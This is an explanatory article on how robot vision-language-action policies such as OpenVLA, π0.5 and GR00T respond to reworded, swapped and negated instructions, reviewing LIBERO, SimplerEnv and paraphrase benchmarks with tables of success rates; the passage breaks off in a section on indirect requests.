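# How robot manipulation policies respond to reworded, negated and unfamiliar instructions

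## Robots that take instructions, and how they are tested

A robot manipulation policy is a learned program that turns camera images and readings of the robot's own state into movements of an arm and gripper. Many recent policies also take an instruction in ordinary language, such as "put the carrot on the plate", so that one program can do many tasks. To find out how much of the instruction a policy uses, researchers reword it, add a "not", or swap in a verb that wasn't in the training data, then watch what the arm does. Most of these experiments date from 2025 and 2026, and most run in simulation, with a single arm at a table.

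### How a vision-language-action model learns

Most of the policies in these experiments are vision-language-action models, or VLAs. Engineers build one from a vision-language model, a network that has learned from internet images and text to describe pictures and answer questions about them. They then train it on recordings of robots at work to output arm movements. The vision-language model inside a VLA is called its backbone.

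*OpenVLA* (2024) describes an openly released system. An image encoder divides the camera picture into patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. A small network, the projector, converts those lists into the form a language model uses for words. The language model, the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, then processes the picture and the instruction together. The OpenVLA team trained the system on 970,000 demonstrations from Open X-Embodiment, a collection of datasets covering many kinds of robot.

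A demonstration is a recording of one performance of a task, often with a person steering the arm by remote control. It holds the images o₁, o₂, … that the camera took, the actions a₁, a₂, … that the arm carried out, and a sentence ℓ that names the task. Training by imitation, or behavioural cloning, adjusts the policy π to make the following sum small over all demonstrations:

Σₜ L(π(oₜ, ℓ), aₜ)

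Here L measures the mismatch between the policy's action and the recorded one. The sum has no term for whether the task was completed or for what the instruction ℓ means. The instruction affects training only to the extent that it helps predict the demonstrator's next movement.

After this broad training, users normally fine-tune the policy by training it further on a smaller set of demonstrations from their own robot and tasks. In these sets, every demonstration of a task is often labelled with the same sentence, called the task's canonical instruction.

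VLA developers had good reason to expect their policies to understand more than ten or a hundred memorised sentences. Robot data is scarce, and *OpenVLA* puts even the largest manipulation datasets at 100,000 to a million examples. Policies trained only on such data could cope with a moved object or a change of lighting, but they struggled with clutter, new objects and instructions outside the training set. Vision and language models trained on internet-scale data handle such novelty far better, so a policy built on one might too.

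In an early comparison that gave the idea some support, OpenVLA tested several backbones on real-robot data. Two of them, LLaVA and IDEFICS-1, did about equally well when the scene held a single object. When it held several and the robot had to pick the one named in the instruction, LLaVA's success rate was 35 percentage points higher, so the choice of backbone affected how well the robot matched words to objects. The comparison does not show whether a backbone's ability to handle rewording, negation and rare verbs also remains after training on arm movements.

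### LIBERO-Goal: ten tasks in one kitchen

*LIBERO* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) introduced 130 simulated tasks to study how robots can keep learning new skills without losing old ones. VLA researchers have since adopted it as a standard test. Its most important suite for language is LIBERO-Goal, whose ten tasks all start with the same objects in the same places. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) point out in *LIBERO-Para* that the instruction is therefore the only cue to which task the robot should do.

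Four of the instructions involve the bowl. Depending on the instruction, the robot has to put it on the plate, on the stove, on top of the cabinet, or in the top drawer, which it must first open. Two involve the wine bottle, which goes on the rack or on top of the cabinet. The remaining four are to put the cream cheese in the bowl, push the plate to the front of the stove, open the cabinet's middle drawer, and turn on the stove. Each object has only one name throughout, so the stove is never called a "cooker" or a "hob".

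People recorded 50 demonstrations of each task, 500 for the whole suite, by steering the simulated arm with a desktop 3D controller. Each task's goal is a set of conditions on the scene, such as On(bowl, plate). Software checks these conditions and ends the trial as a success as soon as all of them hold.

A policy that ignored the instruction and performed one of the ten trained movements at random would succeed about one time in ten. Six of the seven policy configurations that Kim and colleagues ran scored above 96%, so those policies clearly use the instruction in some way. But the standard test repeats the canonical instructions, and a policy can score high on familiar wording without using its meaning.

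An experiment in the original LIBERO work suggests that a policy may need little language to score well. Liu and colleagues replaced the instructions in another suite, which has ten longer tasks, with bare labels such as "Task 5". Averaged over the course of training, the success rate was 0.50 with labels and 0.48 with the real sentences under the same text encoder, a difference well within the noise. They suspected that the encoded sentences had served as bags of words that only distinguished one task from another. Their policies were older and much smaller than VLAs and had no vision-language backbone, so the result does not carry over directly, but it does show that a policy can score equally well on the benchmark without instructions that describe the task.

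### One trial: "turn on the stove"

For a version of OpenVLA fine-tuned on LIBERO-Goal, the simulator sets up the kitchen and renders a camera image, which the policy receives at 224 by 224 pixels. Software splits the instruction "turn on the stove" into tokens (words or pieces of words) and puts them in one sequence with the image patches. The language model then produces seven tokens that represent an action instead of a text answer. Three stand for the shift of the robot's hand along each axis, three for its rotation, and one for the gripper.

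A language model can only choose from a fixed vocabulary, but movements are continuous, so OpenVLA rounds them. For each of the seven numbers, it divides the range from the 1st to the 99th percentile of the training data into 256 equal bins. It represents these bins with the 256 least-used entries in Llama's vocabulary. If the range for sideways shifts ran from −2 to +2 centimetres, each bin would be about 0.16 millimetres wide, and bin 192 would mean a shift of roughly one centimetre.

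The controller moves the arm by the decoded amounts, and the camera takes a new picture. The cycle repeats with the same instruction about six times a second on a high-end desktop graphics card. The trial counts as a success if the robot turns the stove's knob and the simulator registers the stove as on before the step limit. Otherwise, it counts as a failure.

In this loop, the words enter as tokens alongside the image, and no separate stage parses the sentence or writes down a goal. The effect of the words can be seen only in the robot's movement. In this suite, "turn" occurs in only one of the ten instructions, so that word alone would be enough to select the right behaviour.

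Later VLAs keep the loop and differ mainly in how the movement comes out of the backbone. Five systems recur in the experiments on wording:

- π0 (2024), from the company Physical Intelligence, joins a backbone named PaliGemma to a separate action module. The module works by flow matching: it starts from random numbers and refines them in steps into a short run of movements, without any tokens.
- π0.5 (2025) is its successor, with a similar design and training meant to help it work in unfamiliar places.
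- OpenVLA-OFT (2025) is OpenVLA with a revised fine-tuning method, and it predicts a whole chunk of upcoming actions in a single pass.
- GR00T is Nvidia's family of VLAs, which the company developed chiefly with humanoid robots in mind.
- SmolVLA (2025), from the company Hugging Face, is a compact VLA of about 450 million parameters that can run on ordinary hardware.

### SimplerEnv and the Bridge tasks

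LIBERO's demonstrations come from the same simulator as its tests. In the other common test bed, the policy learns from recordings of a real robot and then controls a simulated copy of it. The recordings come from BridgeData V2 (Bridge), a collection of household manipulation with a small arm, the WidowX. *Act with Intent* (2026), which compares GR00T and π0.5 on this test bed, reports that Bridge contains 53,192 recordings at five frames a second. They last about seven seconds on average.

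Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, built the simulated side, which most researchers call SimplerEnv. They replayed recorded actions in the simulator and tuned the stiffness and damping of the virtual joints until the arm traced the path of the real one. They then erased the robot and loose objects from a photograph of the real scene and placed simulated ones in front of it, using surface textures from real images where the difference was noticeable. Some policies are very sensitive to such details. On another simulated robot in the study, one policy failed every trial until the team corrected the arm's colours, then succeeded in 29.3% of trials.

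SimplerEnv has four Bridge tasks: put the spoon on the towel, put the carrot on the plate, stack the green block on the yellow block, and put the eggplant in the yellow basket. Each task has 24 fixed starting layouts. In the spoon task, for example, the spoon and towel occupy two corners of a 15-centimetre square, which allows twelve arrangements, and the spoon lies in one of two orientations.

Li and colleagues wanted the simulator to rank policies in the same order as real trials, not to reproduce real success rates exactly. It ranked the three policies they compared correctly on all but one of the Bridge tasks. They also checked that changes of background, lighting, table texture and camera position had similar effects in simulation and in reality. They ran no such check for changes of wording, so there is less direct evidence that simulated and real behaviour match when the wording changes.

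A high SimplerEnv score also does not by itself show that a policy carried its skill over from real recordings, because the benchmark does not restrict what a policy trains on. *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?* (2026) illustrates this by training policies on scripted demonstrations from the simulator itself, five for each of the official layouts.

### INT-ACT and its three scores

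Four tasks with short, fixed instructions say little about language. Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *From Intention to Execution*, therefore expanded SimplerEnv's Bridge tasks into a suite of 50, named INT-ACT. Some of the new tasks bring in unfamiliar objects, some add clutter or call for common sense, and three categories change only the language, with four tasks in each:

| Category | What changes in the instruction |
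|---|---|
| Verb wording | A rarer or more roundabout expression replaces the usual verb |
| Negation | A "not" or "don't" applies to an object irrelevant to the task |
| Appearance | A description replaces the object's name, as in "purple object" for the eggplant |

In the negation category, the robot still has a task to perform, because the negated words refer to something other than the object it should move.

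Each policy attempts every task in 24 scene configurations, with three random seeds per configuration, for a total of 72 trials per task and 288 per language category. Fang and colleagues ran the suite on π0, on two other VLAs, SpatialVLA and Magma, and on Octo, an earlier policy without a vision-language backbone. They tested two versions of π0. One is the released model, fine-tuned on Bridge. The other, which they label "scratch", still starts from a pretrained backbone, PaliGemma, but the only robot data it has seen is Bridge.

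INT-ACT records intention, grasp and success for every trial. Intention is correct if the gripper comes within 5 centimetres of the right object at any moment, and grasp is correct if it takes hold of that object at any moment. Success requires the robot to complete the whole task. The intention rate is the share of trials with a correct intention, and the success rate is the share in which the robot reaches the instructed outcome.

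In a hypothetical trial, a robot is told to "put the carrot on the plate". The arm moves to the carrot and stops two centimetres above it, so intention is correct. The fingers close and lift the carrot, so grasp is correct too. The carrot then slips on the way across the table and lands beside the plate, so the trial is a failure despite the correct intention and grasp. If the fingers had closed too early and missed the carrot, only intention would have been correct. If the arm had gone to the plate and stayed there, the robot would have received no credit.

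Real results on this task show the same pattern. With the ordinary instruction, the fine-tuned π0 approached the carrot in all 72 trials (an intention rate of 100%), grasped it in 44 and got it onto the plate in 26 (a success rate of 36%). The intention rate suggests that the policy had trouble with gripping and placing, which could be mistaken for a failure to follow the instruction if only the success rate were reported.

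The intention rate can also mislead. It covers only the object to be moved, so a robot that carried the carrot to the wrong destination would still get full marks for intention and grasp. An arm that passed close to the carrot on its way elsewhere would also score for intention. The original SimplerEnv scenes contain only the object and its destination, so the arm has little else to reach for, whatever the instruction says. A high intention rate is better evidence that the robot is following the instruction if the scene includes a plausible wrong choice. In their case studies of scenes with distractor objects, Fang and colleagues also counted how often the robot moved the wrong object.

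## Keyword triggering and the use of meaning: what each kind of edit can show

A robot that moves the right object may have used the whole instruction, reacted to one familiar word, or repeated the action that always went with that scene in training. The success rate can be identical in all three cases. Editing the instruction can distinguish these explanations only if they predict different behaviour after the edit, so it helps to write down the predictions before looking at the results.

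### Three idealised policies

A scene-only policy depends only on the observation o, so π(o, ℓ) = f(o) for every instruction ℓ.

A keyword-triggered policy has learned a few words, each of which sets off a trained behaviour. Let k(ℓ) be whichever of those words occurs in the instruction ℓ. Then π(o, ℓ) = g(o, k(ℓ)), so the rest of the instruction has no effect. If none of the words occurs, the policy still outputs some default movements. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) describes something similar, instruction-conditioned retrieval, in which the instruction selects a familiar trajectory.

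A whole-sentence policy does what the sentence asks for in the current scene. Adding "not" or "except", or changing the verb, can change its behaviour even if every familiar noun stays the same.

Actual policies can fall between these three, and one policy can behave like a scene-only policy in some scenes and not in others.

### Two requirements

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-PRO*, define a task as an instruction ℓ, an environment e and a success test G on the state of the scene. Each instruction therefore has a set of acceptable outcomes. For negated instructions, an outcome has to be the whole course of a trial and not just its final state, because a robot that must not touch the cup has already failed if it lifts the cup and puts it back. Let A(ℓ, e) be the set of trials that would satisfy a person who gave instruction ℓ in environment e. A policy that uses the meaning of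 its instructions should meet two requirements:

- **Invariance.** If A(ℓ, e) = A(ℓ′, e), then P(τ | ℓ, e) = P(τ | ℓ′, e), where τ is the course of a trial. Instructions with the same acceptable outcomes should produce the same behaviour, apart from chance.
- **Responsiveness.** If A(ℓ, e) ≠ A(ℓ′, e), then P(τ ∈ A(ℓ′, e) | ℓ′, e) should be as high as the policy's motor skill allows. When the acceptable outcomes differ, the behaviour should change to fit the new ones.

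Whether two instructions are equivalent can depend on the scene. "Pick up the cup" and "pick up the thing left of the bowl" are equivalent only when the cup is the thing left of the bowl.

Researchers usually test a weaker form of invariance, equal success rates, which allows the arm to take a different route to the same result. Testing responsiveness is complicated by the fact that one behaviour can satisfy two instructions with different meanings. A robot that pushes the cup satisfies both "push the cup" and "push something", so this pair can't show whether the robot responds to the change in meaning. A useful test needs a new instruction that the old behaviour would not satisfy.

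A scene-only policy meets the invariance requirement perfectly, for any paraphrase anyone could write.

### A cup and a bowl

Suppose a cup and a bowl are on a tabletop. In every training demonstration with this arrangement, the instruction was "push the cup" and the arm pushed the cup away from the robot. Demonstrations of "push the bowl" came from other arrangements. The keyword-triggered policy has learned "cup" and "bowl" as its keywords, and the whole-sentence policy has the motor skill for every action listed in the table.

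| Edit | Instruction | Scene-only | Keyword-triggered | Whole-sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original) | "push the cup" | pushes cup | pushes cup | pushes cup |
| Paraphrase, same noun | "give the cup a push" | pushes cup | pushes cup | pushes cup |
| Paraphrase, new noun | "push the mug" | pushes cup | default behaviour | pushes cup |
| Swap | "push the bowl" | pushes cup | pushes bowl | pushes bowl |
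| Bare prohibition | "do not push the cup" | pushes cup | pushes cup | stays still |
| Exclusion | "push anything except the cup" | pushes cup | pushes cup | pushes bowl |
| Opposite verb | "pull the cup" | pushes cup | pushes cup | pulls cup |
| Unknown verb | "topple the cup" | pushes cup | pushes cup | knocks cup over |

All three policies respond the same way to the paraphrase that keeps "cup". Replacing "cup" with "mug" distinguishes the keyword-triggered policy from the other two because it removes the trigger, but only if that policy's default is something other than pushing the cup. The swap distinguishes the scene-only policy from the other two. The opposite verb, the unknown verb and both kinds of negation distinguish the whole-sentence policy from the other two, which both keep pushing the cup.

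No single edit is guaranteed to distinguish all three policies, but a swap and an exclusion together are enough. The scene-only policy pushes the cup both times, the keyword-triggered policy pushes the bowl after the swap and the cup after the exclusion, and the whole-sentence policy pushes the bowl both times. A swap together with "push the mug" would be a weaker test, since a keyword-triggered policy that defaults to the cup would pass it.

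These predictions assume that the keywords are nouns. If "push" were the trigger, "pull the cup" would remove it and "push the bowl" would keep it. A researcher who doesn't know which word is the trigger has to change the words one at a time.

### From unchanged success to understanding

Suppose a policy succeeds in 95% of trials with the canonical instruction and in 94% with a paraphrase. The argument that it understood the paraphrase needs four premises:

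1. The policy succeeds with the canonical instruction. Researchers measure this directly.
2. The paraphrase asks for the same outcome in this scene. Someone has to check this, and a paraphrase that looks harmless can fail the check.
3. The policy succeeds about as often with the paraphrase. This is also a measurement, although with 50 trials a gap of several points can be chance.
4. Only a policy that works out what the paraphrase asks for could succeed with it. This is an assumption, and it is false if the scene alone identifies the task or if the paraphrase keeps a trained keyword.

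Zhou and colleagues found a case in which the scene was enough to send the arm to the right object. The task was "pick up the salad dressing and place it in the basket". When they replaced the whole instruction with strings such as "xxx", the arm followed nearly the same path and still went for the salad dressing. When they restored the instruction but removed the bottle, the arm made the grasping movement where the bottle usually stood. They give these as illustrations, not as a measured rate, but one such case is enough to show that a policy can succeed under a changed instruction without using it.

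Sendai, Matsushima and Iwasawa (2026), in *MINERVA*, built a policy that receives a task number from 1 to 40 instead of a sentence and uses it to look up a learned vector for that task. The rest of the policy is a small image network with no pretraining and a module that outputs movements. It has 0.54 million parameters, compared with billions in most VLAs, and succeeded in 95.75% of trials across LIBERO's four standard suites of ten tasks each.

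Sendai and colleagues also ran their policies on *LIBERO-Plus*, a benchmark of altered LIBERO tasks, some of which have reworded instructions. Because the policies take only task numbers, they converted each reworded instruction to the number of its original task, and the success rate showed almost no change. Only this conversion involved interpreting language, and it only required picking one of forty known tasks.

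This policy relies on its task number as well as the scene. Shifting the numbers within each suite, so that every task arrived with another task's number, cut the success rate of a slightly larger version from 96.75% to 6.5%. The number determines almost everything the policy does, yet it is only an index. So when a policy fails without the right instruction, the failure shows that it needs the instruction to select a task, but not that it uses the instruction's meaning.

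### How much the scene gives away

Whether a paraphrase test has any force depends on whether the policy needs the instruction in that scene. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency*, measured this by giving the policy another task's instruction from the same suite while scoring the original task. If it still completes the original task, it did not need the instruction. They define the language share as

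(success with the right instruction − success with the wrong one) / success with the right instruction

A policy that succeeds in 98% of trials with the right instruction and 49% with the wrong one has a language share of 50%. This figure is an upper bound, because a wrong instruction can also mislead a policy that would have succeeded with no instruction. A blank instruction is a worse test because it is unlike anything in training, so a failure may only mean that the policy handles unfamiliar input badly.

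In *LangForce*, Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a VLA on all four suites with the instructions hidden, which made it a scene-only policy. The table compares its success rates with those of the same model trained normally, and adds the language share that Li, Tan and colleagues measured for π0.5.

| LIBERO suite | How its tasks differ | Trained without instructions | Trained normally | Language share of π0.5 |
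|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | Each target comes with its own set of other objects | 99.6% | 98.8% | 67% |
| Spatial | One goal, different starting positions | 90.2% | 97.8% | 27% |
| Long | Longer tasks, mostly in different scenes | 86.0% | 92.0% | 39% |
| Goal | Ten goals in one scene | 9.8% | 97.4% | 100% |

On LIBERO-Goal, the scene-only policy does about as well as picking one of the ten tasks at random. On the other three suites, it comes close to the full policy or matches it. π0.5 depends on the instruction for two thirds of its success on LIBERO-Object, even though a policy can succeed there without it. For OpenVLA-OFT, this language share is 2% on LIBERO-Object and 100% on LIBERO-Goal.

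A short calculation in *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* (2025) explains why training tolerates a scene-only policy. Let H stand for uncertainty, v for the view of the scene and a for the action. The information that the instruction adds about the action is

I(a; ℓ | v) = H(a | v) − H(a | v, ℓ) = H(ℓ | v) − H(ℓ | v, a) ≤ H(ℓ | v)

If the camera view leaves at most ε bits of uncertainty about the instruction, then knowing the instruction as well removes at most ε bits of uncertainty about the action. For a policy trained to maximise the likelihood of the demonstrated actions, ignoring the instruction therefore raises the best achievable loss by at most ε bits. On LIBERO-Object, ε is close to zero. At the start of a LIBERO-Goal trial, ten tasks are equally likely, so ε is log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. It shrinks once the arm starts moving, because the camera view then shows where the arm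 is heading.

The inequality implies that training gains little from the instruction, but the policy may still follow it. In *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), Xie and Alanwar fine-tuned OpenVLA on LIBERO-Goal with a coloured square in the corner of every training image, using one colour for each task so that the square alone identified the task. When the instruction conflicted with the square, the policy still followed the instruction in 92% of trials, compared with 93% for a control without squares. They argue that the pretrained model could already use the words, so no training error remained from which it could learn the colours.

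### Why benchmarks disagreed about wording

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reported that VLAs were largely insensitive to language. It tested ten policies on LIBERO tasks altered in seven ways, including changes to camera angle, lighting and instruction wording. Rewording the instruction lowered success rates by 25.3 percentage points on average, the second-smallest drop of the seven. *LIBERO-Para* (Kim and colleagues) found that paraphrases lowered success rates by 22 to 52 points and concluded that policies match surface wording.

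Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of suites. *LIBERO-Para* uses only LIBERO-Goal, where a policy needs the instruction. *LIBERO-Plus* covers all four suites, so its average includes many scenes in which a policy can succeed without using the instruction. When Fei and colleagues blanked the instruction, OpenVLA-OFT's success rate on LIBERO-Object barely changed. Xie and Alanwar point out that the same policy lost most of its success on LIBERO-Goal in that experiment.

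The loss also varied widely between policies. OpenVLA-OFT lost 15.6 points to rewording, while the original OpenVLA lost 49.7 of its 76.5 points. Li, Tan and colleagues found that OpenVLA has a language share of at least 97% on every suite, which is consistent with its larger loss. Across the twelve policy-suite pairs they tested, paraphrases clearly reduced performance only where the language share was high, but a high share did not always lead to a loss. π0.5 lost nothing to paraphrases on LIBERO-Object, where its share was 67%.

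The type of paraphrase also matters. OpenVLA-OFT's performance on LIBERO-Goal fell about three times as much with the paraphrases in *LIBERO-Para*, which also replace object names, as with those of Li, Tan and colleagues, which keep the names.

Fei and colleagues considered whether keyword matching could explain why OpenVLA-OFT's success fell so little when instructions were reworded. They thought it unlikely, because some of the rewordings replaced an object's name with a common-sense description. But on LIBERO-Object the policy would have succeeded anyway, even if it relies on keywords in other suites, so results pooled over four suites can't rule out keyword triggering on LIBERO-Goal.

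### Swapped instructions

A swap keeps the scene fixed and gives the policy the instruction for a different task that is possible in that scene. *When Vision Overrides Language* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) introduced this design for LIBERO, and later experiments show how much the result depends on the suite.

On LIBERO-Goal, policies follow the swapped instruction. *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) tested two versions of GR00T. They almost never completed the task the starting layout was designed for, and completed the newly named task in 92.0% and 96.0% of trials. Xie and Alanwar measured 97% for OpenVLA-OFT.

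In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) changed LIBERO-Object instructions to name another visible, reachable object. The arm still went for the original object in 86.5% to 98.3% of trials, depending on the policy. On physical robots, it did so in 80.8% of trials with π0.5 and 94.2% with GR00T. Xie and Alanwar found a more even split for π0.5 in simulation, where it completed the instructed task in 28% of trials, the scene's usual task in 30% and neither in 42%. It isn't clear why their π0.5 went for the old target so much less often than the π0.5 that Jiang and colleagues tested.

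So on LIBERO-Goal these policies are not scene-only. The swap can't show more than that, because the new instruction also comes from training, and a keyword-triggered policy or a lookup table would follow it too. Xie and Alanwar's degraded instructions are a little more informative. When only the content words were left, OpenVLA-OFT completed the instructed task in 74% of trials instead of 97%. A policy triggered purely by nouns and verbs should have done just as well, so the missing small words, or the unfamiliar look of the string, had some effect.

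In *LangGap*, Hou and Zhao (2026) kept LIBERO layouts fixed but gave instructions absent from training, asking for new combinations of the objects and destinations already on the table. Success on these tasks started at 0%. Targeted training raised it to 90% for a single new task, but only to 28% when the policy had to learn many at once. The initial 0% could mean that the policy did not understand the new request or that it had never learned the movement.

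### Other reasons for a failed trial

Recording where the arm goes, as the intention rate does, helps to rule out poor motor skill, the most common alternative explanation. In Jiang and colleagues' LIBERO-Object swaps, the arm usually went to the old target and handled it competently, so poor motor skill can't explain the result.

In *CoBoVLA* (Arora, Agarwal and Agrawal, 2026), the policy first translates the instruction into a short series of codes, and the parts that move the arm receive only those codes. Researchers can therefore distinguish errors in interpreting the instruction from errors in movement. On the *LIBERO-Para* paraphrases, the policy succeeded in 91.0% of trials when the codes were right, almost exactly its rate with the standard instructions, and in 27.2% when they were wrong. In 181 trials the codes matched another trained task, and the robot carried out that task in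 175 of them. For example, replacing "cabinet" with "sideboard" in "put the bowl on top of the cabinet" usually produced the codes for putting the bowl on the plate. Most VLAs have no such readable stage, so researchers have to infer the misunderstanding from the robot's movement.

A paraphrase is meant to ask for the same thing as the original instruction, but ambiguous wording can change the request. One member of Li, Tan and colleagues' team read 240 of the team's paraphrases, all approved as equivalent by a language model, and judged that 78 (32%) changed the task. The losses on the remaining paraphrases stayed within the original margins of error, so ambiguity did not explain the result. But one person's judgement is a weak check, and ambiguity could explain similar results elsewhere.

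The sentence that reaches the policy may not be the one the researcher intended. Arora and colleagues found that some versions of the LIBERO software take the instruction from a file that rewords the instructions for five of the ten LIBERO-Goal tasks. On those five tasks, SmolVLA succeeded in 11 of 50 trials with the reworded text and 37 of 50 with the usual wording. A researcher who missed this would have reported a paraphrase result as the baseline.

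No completed task is an acceptable response to an impossible request such as "eat the cream cheese", so a success rate of zero doesn't show how the policy interpreted the sentence. The language share on LIBERO-Long has the same problem, because the other tasks' instructions can't be carried out in the scene. Jang and colleagues therefore check after every step whether the robot has completed any of the scene's ten tasks, and sort the remaining trials by whether the gripper touched something, the arm moved without contact, or the robot stayed within 5 centimetres of its starting position. With an empty instruction, one version of GR00T completed the scene's designated task in only 6.5% of trials, but it completed one of the ten tasks in 63.0% of trials and never stayed still.

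## Rewording that keeps the meaning

Paraphrasing is the only edit to an instruction that should leave the robot's behavior unchanged. LIBERO-Goal is well suited to testing this because the scene alone doesn't determine which task the robot should do.

Roboticists were allowing for free wording before large VLAs were common. In *Modularity through Attention*, Zhou, Sonawani and colleagues (2022) trained a small policy on template sentences to pick up, push or put down one of six objects. At test time, they accepted free wording, including typing errors. In simulation, the policy succeeded in 97.2% of pushing trials and 82.4% of trials overall. Its text encoder came from CLIP, a network that matches pictures with captions, so the policy could use word meanings learned outside the robot data.

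### Forty-three ways to reword ten instructions

*LIBERO-Para* is the most detailed test of this kind for VLAs. Kim and colleagues reworded the ten LIBERO-Goal instructions without changing anything else, including the kitchen, the starting positions and the conditions for success. None of the reworded instructions appear in the training data.

The paraphrases vary the wording of the action and of the object independently. The table shows each type of change, applied to "turn on the stove".

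| Part reworded | Type of change | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Object | Added word | "Turn on the gas stove" |
| Object | Everyday synonym | "Turn on the cooker" |
| Object | Synonym that fits this scene | "Turn on the cooktop" |
| Action | Added adverb | "Carefully turn on the stove" |
| Action | Everyday synonym | "Fire up the stove" |
| Action | Synonym that fits this scene | "Switch on the stove" |
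| Action | Two linked steps | "Go to the stove and turn it on" |
| Action | Subordinate clause | "Turn on the stove so that it becomes hot" |
| Action | Statement of need | "I need the stove turned on" |
| Action | Polite question | "Could you turn on the stove?" |
| Action | Request for permission | "May I have the stove turned on?" |
| Action | Question that implies the request | "Is the stove heating up?" |
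| Action | Hint | "The stove is still off" |

The three object changes and ten action changes give 43 types of paraphrase, 13 that use a single change and 30 that combine an object change with an action change. For example, "Is the range hot yet?" renames the stove and turns the command into a question. There are 4,092 paraphrases in total, with about 100 for most types and between 386 and 423 for each original instruction.

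A language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, wrote the sentences. It reworded the action and the object separately, checked the results, combined them and checked again. The prompts ruled out added colours, sizes and positions, as well as names that could fit something else on the table, such as "dish", which might mean the plate or the bowl.

Fifteen people then judged whether each of 205 randomly sampled paraphrases would lead to the same successful behaviour in its particular scene, which is very close to the condition for invariance. A majority accepted 204 of them. When Kim and colleagues required agreement from at least 12 of the 15 people, the number fell to 183, and most of the disputed sentences were suggestions, statements or other indirect requests. Changed meaning is therefore a much smaller worry here than in the paraphrases of Li, Tan and colleagues, where one reader rejected about a third,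 but it remains a worry for the indirect requests.

### What the policies lost

Kim and colleagues ran seven configurations on every paraphrase with five random seeds, about 143,000 trials in all. Xiaomi-Robotics-0, X-VLA and VLA-Adapter, all openly released VLAs, appear here for the first time. The systems range in size from 0.6 billion parameters (VLA-Adapter) to 7.5 billion (OpenVLA-OFT). In the last three columns, "kept" means the sentence retains the object's name, with or without an added word, and "replaced" means it uses a synonym.

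| Configuration | Original wording | All paraphrases | Drop (points) | Object name kept | Object name replaced | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiaomi-Robotics-0 | 98.8% | 76.0% | 22.8 | 89.4% | 63.8% | 25.6 |
| π0.5 | 97.6% | 71.4% | 26.2 | 88.5% | 56.0% | 32.5 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, trained on four suites | 96.1% | 63.7% | 32.4 | 90.4% | 39.4% | 51.0 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, trained on LIBERO-Goal | 97.9% | 64.7% | 33.2 | 90.0% | 41.7% | 48.3 |
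| X-VLA | 97.8% | 62.1% | 35.7 | 80.2% | 46.1% | 34.1 |
| π0.5, backbone frozen in fine-tuning | 78.6% | 39.1% | 39.5 | 50.0% | 30.2% | 19.8 |
| VLA-Adapter | 98.2% | 46.3% | 51.9 | 66.2% | 29.1% | 37.1 |

The standard test does not reveal these differences. VLA-Adapter scores second-highest with the original wording but second-lowest with paraphrases. Freezing π0.5's backbone did not make the model more robust to paraphrasing, although freezing should preserve the backbone's existing language ability.

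*IndustrialVLA-Bench* (Wang, Rao and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on six released systems in summer 2026. Two of them, π0.5 and Xiaomi-Robotics-0, were also in the original study, and their new scores of 71.3% and 75.7% are close to the original ones. GR00T N1.7 scored 74.3%. UnifoLM-VLA-0 scored highest, at 82.2%, although Wang and colleagues class that run as a near-reproduction of the official set-up. FastWAM, which learns partly by predicting video, scored lowest, at 51.2%. On the four standard LIBERO suites, the six systems differ by only 1.6 points.

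The table includes two versions of OpenVLA-OFT with the same architecture, one trained on ten tasks and the other on forty. Rewording reduced their performance by nearly the same amount, and the forty-task version lost slightly more when an object had a new name. Training on more tasks therefore did not help these models. The extra tasks added new objects and layouts but few, if any, new names for the old objects, so the comparison leaves open whether training on more wordings would help.

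Kim and colleagues did not train on paraphrases, because machine-written training sentences could have overlapped with their test. In *Rephrase Before You Act*, Watts and Cui (2026) studied a version of π0 that its developers had fine-tuned on several wordings of each task. They found that this training raised success on naturally phrased requests by a fifth, but a single edit to an instruction could still change the success rate by up to 61 percentage points.

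Watts and Cui also gave π0.5 deliberately convoluted instructions. On LIBERO tasks from its fine-tuning data, success fell from 97% to 47%. On tasks left out of fine-tuning, the policy succeeded 52% of the time with canonical instructions, 50% with natural rephrasings and 48% with convoluted ones. Watts and Cui suggest that the policy uses language only where it has learned to during training. If so, the similar scores on unfamiliar tasks are a sign that the policy ignores the wording, not that it is robust to rewording.

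### A new name for the object

Much of the loss in *LIBERO-Para* comes from changing object names. Policies score 19.8 to 51.0 points lower when the names are replaced than when they are kept. The drop is smallest for the frozen π0.5, which started with the lowest score and so had the least room to fall.

Each of these gaps is an average over every kind of action wording, from the plain command to the hint, so it does not show the effect of changing one noun in an otherwise familiar sentence. For sentences in which only the object wording changes, Kim and colleagues list average success rates of 71.8% with everyday synonyms and 70.3% with synonyms that fit the scene, compared with 95.0% for the original instructions. Changing only the object's name therefore lowers the average success rate by about 24 points, whereas the seven gaps in the table average about 35. It seems that a policy can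 often handle one unfamiliar element but has more trouble when the rest of the sentence is unfamiliar too.

Kim and colleagues conclude that policies match surface keywords instead of understanding what the words refer to. The size of the loss supports this conclusion, since a policy that treated "stove" and "range" as synonyms would lose nothing. But a policy that recognized only the nouns it was trained on would score far below 70%, because it would have to guess when all of them were replaced, and a random guess succeeds about one time in ten on this suite.

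Two things could explain the difference. Some sentences keep another word that identifies the task, such as "turn" or "push", each of which occurs in only one of the ten original instructions. The backbone may also represent "range" and "stove" similarly enough that the new word sometimes triggers the old behaviour. In that case, the policy would still be responding to keywords, but it would accept near matches. The averages can't separate these explanations because they combine different sentences and seven configurations that may also differ.

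### Indirect requests

Changes to the action wording reduced success less, perhaps because each object on the table allows only a few actions. When the object names stayed the same, adding a word such as "carefully" left average success at 90.8%, and splitting the command into linked steps left it at 80.2%.

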